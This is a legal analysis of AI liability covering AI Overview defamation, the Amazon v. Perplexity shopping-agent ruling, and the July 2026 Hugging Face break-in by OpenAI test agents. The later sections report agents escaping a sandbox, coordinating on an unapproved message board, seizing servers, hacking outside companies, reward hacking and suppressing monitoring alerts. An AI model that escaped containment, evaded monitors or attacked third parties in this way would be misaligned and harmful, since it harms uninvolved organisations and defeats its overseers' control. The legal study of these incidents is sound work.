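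Google can answer that a complaint doesn't prove a statement false. People also deny true accusations, and a publisher that had to withdraw everything its subjects disputed would publish very little about powerful people. For this reason, courts generally don't treat a denial alone as proof of actual malice. But a newspaper that prints a story despite a denial normally has a source for it. The Overview about Keene cited Wikipedia, and Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If so, a Google employee could have opened the article and seen that it didn't support the Overview.

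Google also argued in Starbuck's case that he had written to its lawyers rather than the engineers responsible for its AI. Adams was not convinced that the legal department fell outside the group responsible, since running such a system is a team effort. Accepting Google's argument would have been unwise, because a company could then avoid knowing about problems by sending every complaint to a department with no control over the product.

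Disclaimers are Google's other defence. In Keene's case, it argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Even a prominent disclaimer is a weak answer to a complaint about a specific falsehood, because a general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't identify the false statement for readers, and the company already knows about it from the complaint.

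### Removing a learned falsehood

A language model that makes a false statement about a person may contain no stored sentence that its developer could delete, as a newspaper could from its website. The falsehood can come from the same parameters that produce the model's true statements about the person, and it may reappear in other words when a user phrases the question differently. Further training on corrected examples may make it rarer without eliminating it, and may change unrelated answers. The falsehood may also return in the next version of the model. Google could therefore know that a statement is false, work hard to stop it and still publish it again.

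Suppose engineers respond to a complaint by reducing how often the falsehood appears, from one answer in five to one in two hundred. Unlike the developer in *Walters*, which had no way of knowing that the statement was false, this developer knows it is false but can't predict which user will see it next. Read literally, the actual malice rule favours the plaintiff, because it depends on what the publisher knew about the statement's truth, not on whether it could predict each publication. A jury might still be reluctant to find that a company that had done so much to fix the problem disregarded the truth. It would be less reluctant if the company had done nothing for seventeen months, as Keene alleges.

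The difficulty of repair is therefore more relevant to negligence, which depends on what a reasonable company would have done. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained in his complaint how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required this so early in the case, but Starbuck will probably need an answer at trial.

Google could stop publishing the statement without repairing the model, by switching off AI Overviews for searches on Keene's name and showing ordinary links. That would inconvenience him and everyone else very little. A chatbot is harder to restrict, because a name can come up in answer to any question. Riehl had asked about a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters, so a filter on users' questions would not have caught the false statement. OpenAI would have had to scan the answers for Walters's name, which might also have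 blocked true statements about him and about other people called Mark Walters.

A Google AI Overview connected several companies with an alleged fraud scheme, and a search made after they had sent Google a formal warning still returned a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. A court in Munich rejected the argument that users could check the links for themselves and ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. An order to stop does not depend on proof that anyone at Google knew the claims were false when the Overview first appeared. Google said it would appeal.

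## Amazon v. Perplexity: the user asks and the agent acts

Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit and got an accusation he hadn't asked for, but a user who tells an AI agent to buy toilet paper usually gets toilet paper. At least one person therefore wanted the result and said so in writing. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI start-up, a federal appeals court had to decide who enters a website when a user sends an AI agent there against the site owner's wishes. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the main American hacking law to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

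### How the Assistant shops

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and works much like Chrome, but includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to buy a 24-pack of toilet paper on Amazon. The browser loads Amazon's page. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant follows them in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

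Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of pages that require a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends to each site. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant this way, which made it harder to block. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser, Search Engine Journal reported. Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it.

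### Authorisation from the user or from Amazon

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. The act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information by doing so. It also lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, so the same words apply in prosecutions and commercial disputes. Amazon added a claim under California's equivalent, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone to access it.

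On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She barred Perplexity's AI agents from those accounts and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data it had collected.

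Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a service that combined people's accounts on different social networks, and it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power needed authorisation from Facebook as well as from Facebook's users. If Perplexity is in Power's position, it needs Amazon's authorisation as well as the shopper's.

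The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it about a week after it was issued, while considering Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The opinion of 4 August

At the hearing in June, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which would then enter Amazon's computers itself. Brittain reported both remarks in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*. On 4 August the panel vacated the injunction (No. 26-1444). It did not answer Hinderaker's question, and it rejected Tung's suggestion on the evidence it had.

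Judge Milan Smith's opinion starts from the word "whoever", which refers to a person. However advanced the Assistant is, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot access a computer in the statute's sense. Perplexity still could, because the definition of "whoever" that Smith cited includes companies. He therefore had to ask whether Perplexity had used the tool to get into Amazon's computers.

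In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers "with the help of the Assistant". It distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analysed authorisation.

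The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were the intruder, its users might be guilty of helping it. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to criminal charges for shopping this way.

Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, but the reasoning is less convincing here because the California statute also covers a person who causes access. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the panel accepted that California may define access more broadly, but said the focus was still on the person accessing or causing the access, and that this was the user. Yet more than one person can cause the same thing. The user causes the purchase by typing the request, and the company whose servers direct the clicks also causes it, in an ordinary sense.

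The judges limited their holding to access under these statutes, by this Assistant, on the evidence before them. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, as quoted in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains access. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

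The ruling was also preliminary. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel did not rule on authorisation or the $5,000 loss.

### How far a prompt can carry intent

Perplexity had also argued that any intent to enter protected pages, such as the checkout, belonged to the user, because the Assistant acted at her direction. The panel did not have to rule on this, but its answer on access leads to much the same conclusion. The statute requires the person who accesses a computer to do so intentionally. If that person is the user, a court has to ask what she intended, and her prompt is the obvious evidence to start with.

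If the user types "log in to my Amazon account and buy the 24-pack", she is asking for the same act that the agent then performs. She wrote the request beforehand, just as Coscia's programs contained their cancellation rules before any order went out. Under the panel's ruling, the user rather than Perplexity accesses Amazon in this case.

That doesn't make her a hacker, because the account is hers. The panel did not decide whether Amazon's ban on AI agents takes away her authorisation to use it this way. Her prompt shows that she meant to enter the account, but not that she knew of the ban. If she had guessed her sister's password and asked the agent to read her sister's orders, the prompt would prove most of what an ordinary hacking charge requires.

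The prompt is much weaker evidence when the user sets only a goal. A café owner might type "find out what my coffee supplier charges the café across the road", expecting a web search. If the agent finds an employee's password in a public file, logs in to the supplier's system and returns the price list, the prompt shows that she wanted the prices, but not that she wanted the agent to break in.

On the panel's reasoning, the café owner may be the one who accessed the supplier's computers, because her browser did it, but she did not do so intentionally. The agent is a tool, so it can't supply the intent. If it works like the Assistant, its developer did not access anything. The owner and the developer may therefore both escape the statute, for different reasons. The Ninth Circuit did not decide such a case, because Amazon was complaining about an agent that did what shoppers asked. The café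 owner's case is closer to the break-ins of July 2026, when AI agents under test entered other companies' systems that nobody had asked them to enter.

Small changes in what she wrote or saw could alter the result:

- If she had added "by any means necessary", a prosecutor would quote it, but people use the phrase loosely. It might show that she accepted a risk of illegal methods, which is recklessness and not intent.
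- If she had watched the agent use the stolen password last week and then sent the same prompt again, she would have been practically certain of what it would do.
- If the agent had shown her the login page and she had clicked "continue", the click would be better evidence than the prompt.
- If she had written "use only public pages", that would be good evidence that she did not intend the login.

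Lawyers already ask similar questions about human legal agents. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that a person can give authority through explicit instructions, settings or permission toggles, or by implication from past dealings. The supplier might also do better in tort than under the hacking statute. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, lists foreseeability and deviation from an assigned task among the factors that already matter in tort law. A court could ask whether the developer should have expected the agent to use a password it found, without deciding whether anyone wanted it to.

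In other cases, the best evidence of intent comes from the developer. Suppose an engineer at a company that makes a shopping agent is told, "Amazon is blocking us again, make it look like Chrome." The user has asked for toilet paper and knows nothing about the block. The instruction would be about as clear evidence of the developer's purpose as Jeremiah Park's testimony about a "decoy" was of Coscia's.

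It might still not be enough, because the developer must also have accessed the computer. The panel knew that Amazon had at first blocked the Assistant, and it placed Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant "at the core of the dispute". It still held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. On facts like these, avoiding a block does not by itself count as access by the developer when it is done from the user's own computer.

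The panel did not decide whether bypassing a block makes access unauthorised, or what happens when the developer has more control. A prosecutor who could persuade a court that the block removed the user's right to enter might charge the developer under the federal provision on wilfully causing someone else's act.

### Supporters and critics

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling. The panel had praised its brief for explaining the system clearly. The EFF considered "thorny questions of AI 'intent'" irrelevant because the Assistant is a tool and users operate it. That is right here, where the shoppers wanted the purchases, but it wouldn't help in the café owner's case. The Knight First Amendment Institute called the decision a win for user control and for independent journalism and research, which also rely on automated tools. McCarthy (2026),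 in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thought the panel had replaced a bad precedent with a better one.

News publishers had taken Amazon's side before the ruling. In its brief, the News/Media Alliance (2026) argued that Perplexity itself accesses the site, and that news organisations can't survive online unless they can control who uses their content.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, agrees that Perplexity should win but criticises the panel for relying on where the software runs. Many AI agents now run on their developers' servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. Two people could type the same request and receive the same toilet paper, yet one developer might have accessed Amazon and the other not, depending on where its agent ran. This is a serious weakness in the ruling, because the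 software's location is not evidence of what anyone wanted.

Wu would presume that a developer whose agent carries out a user's task shares the user's authorisation, unless the website shows that a particular access served the developer's own ends. The law professor Orin Kerr proposed a similar test for shared passwords in 2016, under which someone who uses another person's password is authorised only while acting as that person's legal agent. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, compares a borrowed password to a house key given to an employee so that he can feed the owner's pets. The employee could go in to feed them but not to search the desk.

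Wu's errand test handles the toilet paper example better than the panel's test does, but it does not solve the café owner's case. Wu would place the statute's intent in "the user whose errand the agent was running", and the agent was running the café owner's errand throughout. Yet she never intended the login, and she had no right of access to the supplier's system that a developer could share. Wu limits a legal agent's authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to the task. A court would need a similar limit on intent, or it would treat her as having intended whatever the agent did to get the prices.

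Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, worried that developers cannot tell how much help makes them the ones accessing a site. He also asked where the ruling leaves users. If they are the ones accessing the site, Amazon could sue them instead, at least for breaking its terms. Techdirt raised the same concern but thought a public backlash would probably deter Amazon. Amazon's terms also let it close the accounts of people who use forbidden AI agents, though Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed any over the Assistant.

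Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling on 18 August. It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026) and that the panel had applied the wrong standard when reviewing Chesney's order (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court turned Amazon down on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August opinion sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon can still try to prove that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the early evidence showed.

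## The Hugging Face break-in: an intrusion that nobody asked for

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, whereas Perplexity's shoppers had asked their agent to go to Amazon. Two lawsuits over the break-in are now before a California court. The plaintiffs took most of their facts from OpenAI's own reports, so the parties mainly dispute what OpenAI's staff knew and whether OpenAI can be liable even if they knew nothing.

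### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous activity in its public products. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its newest models, was also involved.

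The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They could reach one outside server, which OpenAI ran so that they could install software packages, and that server was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandbox beforehand. OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' reasoning text (what a model writes before it acts) for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. The tests included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere.

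The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| **12–13 May** | Began leaving one another notes on the package server | |
| **26 May** | Used the server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| **26–27 June** | Took administrator control of the server | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that they need not stop it |
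| **4–5 July** | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the server down and blocked the known route |
| **7–8 July** | Found another way onto the internet | Staff restarted the tests on 7 July |
| **10–13 July** | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet detected the break-in |
| **16–17 July** | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had lost data |
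| **19–21 July** | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to connect the agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes them as coordinating the hack on a message board that nobody had approved. No programmer had written a rule telling them to do this. OpenAI's later review found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training by getting around the limits of their environment, which made them more likely to try it again.

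People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem beforehand. By 27 June the responders knew that agents were using the package server as a message board and to move through the network. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders dealing with the takeover eight days later did not realise that the message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the decision to let the test continue.

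OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying blog post it wrote "should have". A plaintiff's lawyer will quote the blog post, because negligence depends on what a defendant should have done.

### Anthropic's models in other companies' systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search the records of its own security tests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report that the company found Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. Staff had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. In its September assessment of all four, it explained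 that the models had been told that everything around them was a simulation, and judged that they had discounted evidence to the contrary.

That instruction is some evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed. It isn't conclusive, because someone who wanted a model to attack a real company might also tell it that the target was fake, though nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic did this. But Anthropic has a weaker argument than OpenAI about containment, because OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws to get out, whereas Anthropic had left its test environments connected by mistake.

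### Federal law: access first, then damage

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, contains several offences that might apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Each has its own requirement for the defendant's mental state.

| Offence | What the defendant must do | Mental state about damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Obtaining information** | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None, as no damage is necessary |
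| **Damage by sending code** | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program or command | Intent |
| **Reckless damage** | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness |
| **Other damage** | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None, but there must be damage and loss |

A court would first have to decide whether any person accessed Hugging Face. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's agent as a tool that the shopper used. OpenAI's agents had no customer directing them, since OpenAI's own employees set the task and its own computers ran the agents. If the agents were tools, OpenAI was using them. The argument that OpenAI accessed somebody else's computer is therefore stronger than the same argument about Perplexity.

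Three of the four offences also require the access to be intentional, and a prosecution for them would probably fail on that point. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to break into computers, but only the targets in the test. On OpenAI's account, nobody there was practically certain that the agents would enter an outside company's systems once the tests resumed. The fourth offence, damage by sending code, requires intent to cause damage, and there is no sign of that either.

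The result could be different if an engineer had opened the logs on Saturday 11 July, seen agents inside Hugging Face's servers, and let them carry on until Monday to find out how far they would get. She would have known that the access was unauthorised and chosen to let it continue, so a jury could easily find that the rest of the weekend's access was intentional.

English law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to secure unauthorised access, which OpenAI apparently lacked. The Act also has an offence of recklessly impairing a computer, but the defendant must know that his actions are unauthorised.

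### The Morris worm

Cohen and colleagues think an old case helps the prosecution. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He wanted to expose poor security and had designed the program to go unnoticed. It spread much faster than he expected, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. A jury convicted him under an earlier version of the hacking act.

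Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he meant to cause the damage. The Second Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that the word "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage, so it didn't matter that he never meant to crash anything. Congress has since rewritten the damage offences and given each its own mental-state requirement.

The July break-in is clearly similar, because in both cases a person sets off a program that then spreads through other people's computers without further instructions and does more harm than its creator wanted. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a car maker sent a remote software update that caused unintended damage. The court held that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the act.

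*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) doesn't discuss Morris, but its argument best distinguishes his case from OpenAI's. Voss, a software developer rather than a lawyer, observes that even the offences aimed at carelessness require intentional access. Morris met that requirement because he built his program to enter computers where he had no account. Porsche chose to send its update to its customers' cars. Both intended the access and didn't expect the damage, whereas OpenAI didn't expect the access and had built a sandbox to prevent it.

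Voss is right about this, and *Morris* is a poor precedent for prosecuting OpenAI on the known facts. It would be a much better one if documents showed that staff knew their agents regularly entered strangers' systems and kept running the agents anyway. Like Morris, they would then be releasing a program that they expected to end up in other people's computers.

### Was it reckless?

Cohen and colleagues see a plausible case for the offence of reckless damage. OpenAI took a very capable model, told it to exploit software, deliberately switched off safeguards and left it with a restricted link to an outside network. They argue that this could amount to recklessly disregarding a known risk. But recklessness in that offence applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and Voss likewise says that hacking can't be committed negligently.

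The same facts matter more in a civil case, where a jury may have to decide how careless OpenAI was. Voss adds that OpenAI had a published warning. In May, sixteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, released the paper introducing ExploitGym. In their tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", the hidden answers that prove a successful attack, but 90 did not count because the model had exploited a different weakness from the one assigned. When OpenAI's normal filters were switched on, they blocked all of the model's attempted exploits.

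Voss concludes that OpenAI predicted the break-in, which overstates what the paper found. The 90 flags gave OpenAI reason to expect models to use forbidden methods during a test, but they were much weaker evidence that models would attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. The result with the filters on is also less damaging than it looks, because filters that block every exploit prevent anyone from measuring how good the model is at exploits.

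OpenAI's defenders compare the test to a crash test, where engineers may remove a car's brakes without committing a crime. Companies routinely lower refusals for this kind of evaluation, and OpenAI had rules against such an intrusion and a sandbox to enforce them. The comparison works well until 5 July. By then the model had already escaped the sandbox, and two days later OpenAI's engineers repaired the sandbox and started the next run.

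OpenAI can fairly answer that it responded to the first flaw by shutting the server down, removing a shared credential, blocking the vulnerable routes and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. The agents then found another flaw that nobody knew about. In July, Klonick (2026) wrote in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the models got out because "someone left the door open". That is a little unfair to OpenAI, since even the software's maker did not know about the flaw. She is more persuasive in arguing that OpenAI's talk of extraordinarily powerful models distracted from its ordinary failure to control its own tests. The events of 27 June and 5 July, which OpenAI disclosed a month later, support that argument.

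The missing monitors are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the missing filters, because reading the agents' reasoning text would not have spoiled the test. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though the less developed July version might have done worse. Still, a jury could reasonably find that a careful company would have switched on monitoring after 5 July, if not before.

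That would be negligence. To prove recklessness, a plaintiff must show that somebody was aware of the risk and took it anyway, but different people at OpenAI knew different things. The internal team in May knew that an agent had got onto the internet, the June responders knew about the message board, and the leaders in July knew that agents had seized a server. Together, these facts were a fairly clear warning that agents were cooperating to get out. The First Circuit's approach in the Bank of New England case might allow a jury to combine what these people knew, while the D.C. Circuit's approach in the government contractor's case would require the plaintiff to find one person who knew enough.

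Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to lower a safeguard, the risks they considered and who approved it. They say such a record can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. But it can also give a plaintiff the missing proof that the company was aware of the risk. A memo reading "agents may reach outside systems; we have cut the network link and will check the logs hourly" would help the company, but it would help the plaintiff if it mentioned only the risk and not the precautions.

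### LASST's lawsuit

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, though it is the obvious plaintiff. Its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the case appeared to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

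LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. LASST relied on the state's hacking law, which Amazon had also used and under which knowingly causing the access is enough. It also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

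This is more promising than the federal act. Knowledge is usually easier to prove than intent, and "causes" naturally describes what a company does when it sets hundreds of agents to work. Amazon lost on that word because the Ninth Circuit thought the shopper caused the access, but no shopper was involved here.

LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

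LASST relies on the agents' reasoning text as evidence of their knowledge. In it, one agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". Even if those words show that a model recognised what was happening, a court would still have to attribute that recognition to OpenAI. Courts attribute an employee's knowledge to a company, but an agent isn't an employee. Voss recounts an analogy by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, in which a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles customers too roughly, but not for one who leaves the door to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resemble the rough bouncer because they used forbidden means to pursue the goal they had been given. If they were employees, OpenAI would probably be liable. Because they aren't, Weil thinks OpenAI can't be held liable on this basis, and he would impose strict liability instead.

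The allegation about human staff avoids that problem but needs better evidence. LASST points out that OpenAI ran the tests without its classifiers, gave agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended, discovered the takeover on 5 July and resumed them on 7 July. According to the complaint, about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the theory as OpenAI knowing its agents "were running amok".

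Knowing that agents are misbehaving on a company's own server doesn't amount to knowing that they have broken into someone else's. OpenAI says its staff first made the connection between the agents and Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion. LASST may not have to prove that anyone had Hugging Face in mind. It might be enough if an employee knew that agents were using stolen passwords on outside services. But the forbidden internet access that a team saw in May may have been only an agent reading public web pages, which isn't hacking.

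Wilful blindness is also hard to prove on these facts, at least if the California judge follows the Supreme Court's test, which requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth. The responders on 5 July investigated and blocked what they found. Leaving the monitors off was an omission rather than a deliberate step, unless an e-mail shows that someone left them off to avoid finding out.

The Unfair Competition Law also bans "unfair" business practices, and a plaintiff generally doesn't have to prove any state of mind to win on that ground. LASST argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by making other people bear the harm of its unsafe decisions. A judge could accept this without finding that anyone knew about the break-in, though "unfair" is vague enough that the outcome is hard to predict.

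LASST must also show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, so the argument is plausible.

The group wants an injunction and legal fees but no damages. One of the orders it requests would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, including through its agents. If OpenAI didn't know about the July break-in, that order would not have prevented it. A requirement to monitor every test, or to stop a test after a takeover like the one on 5 July, would do more to prevent such break-ins. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction will push the industry to change how it develops models. OpenAI called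 the suit "completely without merit".

### What AB 316 takes away

LASST expects OpenAI to argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. To block this argument, LASST cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

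LASST concludes from this that OpenAI, as developer and deployer, "is thus responsible". That inference skips a step. A defence lets a defendant escape liability even when the plaintiff has proved every element of a claim, so removing a defence still leaves the plaintiff to prove those elements. The state hacking law still requires that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the section doesn't create knowledge that nobody had.

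Consider three things that OpenAI's lawyers might tell the judge:

- "The agents chose to attack Hugging Face, so the agents are responsible." The section rules this out.
- "No employee knew that the agents were in Hugging Face's systems." This denies an element of LASST's claim, and OpenAI can still argue it.
- "OpenAI didn't cause the access, because the agents decided on it themselves." This is phrased as a denial too, but it is the autonomy argument under another name, and a judge should probably reject it.

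The section therefore helps LASST prove that OpenAI caused the access, but does little to show that OpenAI did so knowingly. It would be more useful in a negligence case, because the plaintiff would not have to prove a guilty mind and a jury might otherwise accept "the AI did it by itself" as a reason to find nobody at fault.

The act still allows arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. OpenAI could argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen an attack through an unknown flaw, or that some blame belongs to the maker of the package server or to the users who left their Hugging Face credentials exposed online. These arguments may conflict with the ban. For example, "We couldn't have foreseen that the agents would do this" is an argument about foreseeability, but it depends on the agents having acted on their own. Courts will have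 to decide how much evidence of the agents acting on their own a jury may hear.

The section has no effect on criminal cases. The executive order that President Trump signed in June tells the Attorney General to prioritise hacking prosecutions involving AI, but it does not change what prosecutors must prove. Voss notes that the order targets people who deliberately use agents to break in.

### California's lawsuit

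The state's own case covers OpenAI's testing as a whole. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort) and of breaking the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. He is seeking an injunction, an order to stop the harm, OpenAI's profits from the risky practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

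Bonta's statement on the case also uses the word "knowingly", but he applies it to something different than LASST does. He said that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI knew that it was testing, and it knew which safeguards were off because it had switched them off. The state has to show that the company knew, or at least should have known, how dangerous the testing was, but it doesn't have to show that anyone knew about the Hugging Face break-in.

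The knowledge required for public nuisance may depend on how the judge sees the conduct. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes. The court looked for proof that the companies actually knew of the hazard, but the state did not have to show that they knew which children would swallow the paint. Under the same test, a plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI knew its agents were prone to escape and attack outsiders, but not that it knew whom they would attack.

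Bonta calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. His main evidence is that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Stanciuc lists the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among the systems involved. Agents also reached records containing employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

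The value of the eighty incidents as evidence depends on when OpenAI found out about them. After July the company searched millions of old records with better monitors, and an incident discovered in August doesn't show what anyone knew in June. If somebody at OpenAI noticed the RubyGems attack when it happened in May, restarting the tests on 7 July looks much worse. If nobody did, the attack shows only that the danger was real, and perhaps that the company wasn't looking for such incidents.

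Evidence from after July can still support an injunction, because injunctions govern future conduct. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that the complaint includes among its evidence OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends least on anyone's state of mind. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show that statements were likely to deceive people, not that the speaker meant to deceive them. Bonta contrasts OpenAI's safety promises with models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and attack third parties. OpenAI can answer that it published many of these findings itself, which is reasonable for statements it made after August but less so for earlier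 ones.

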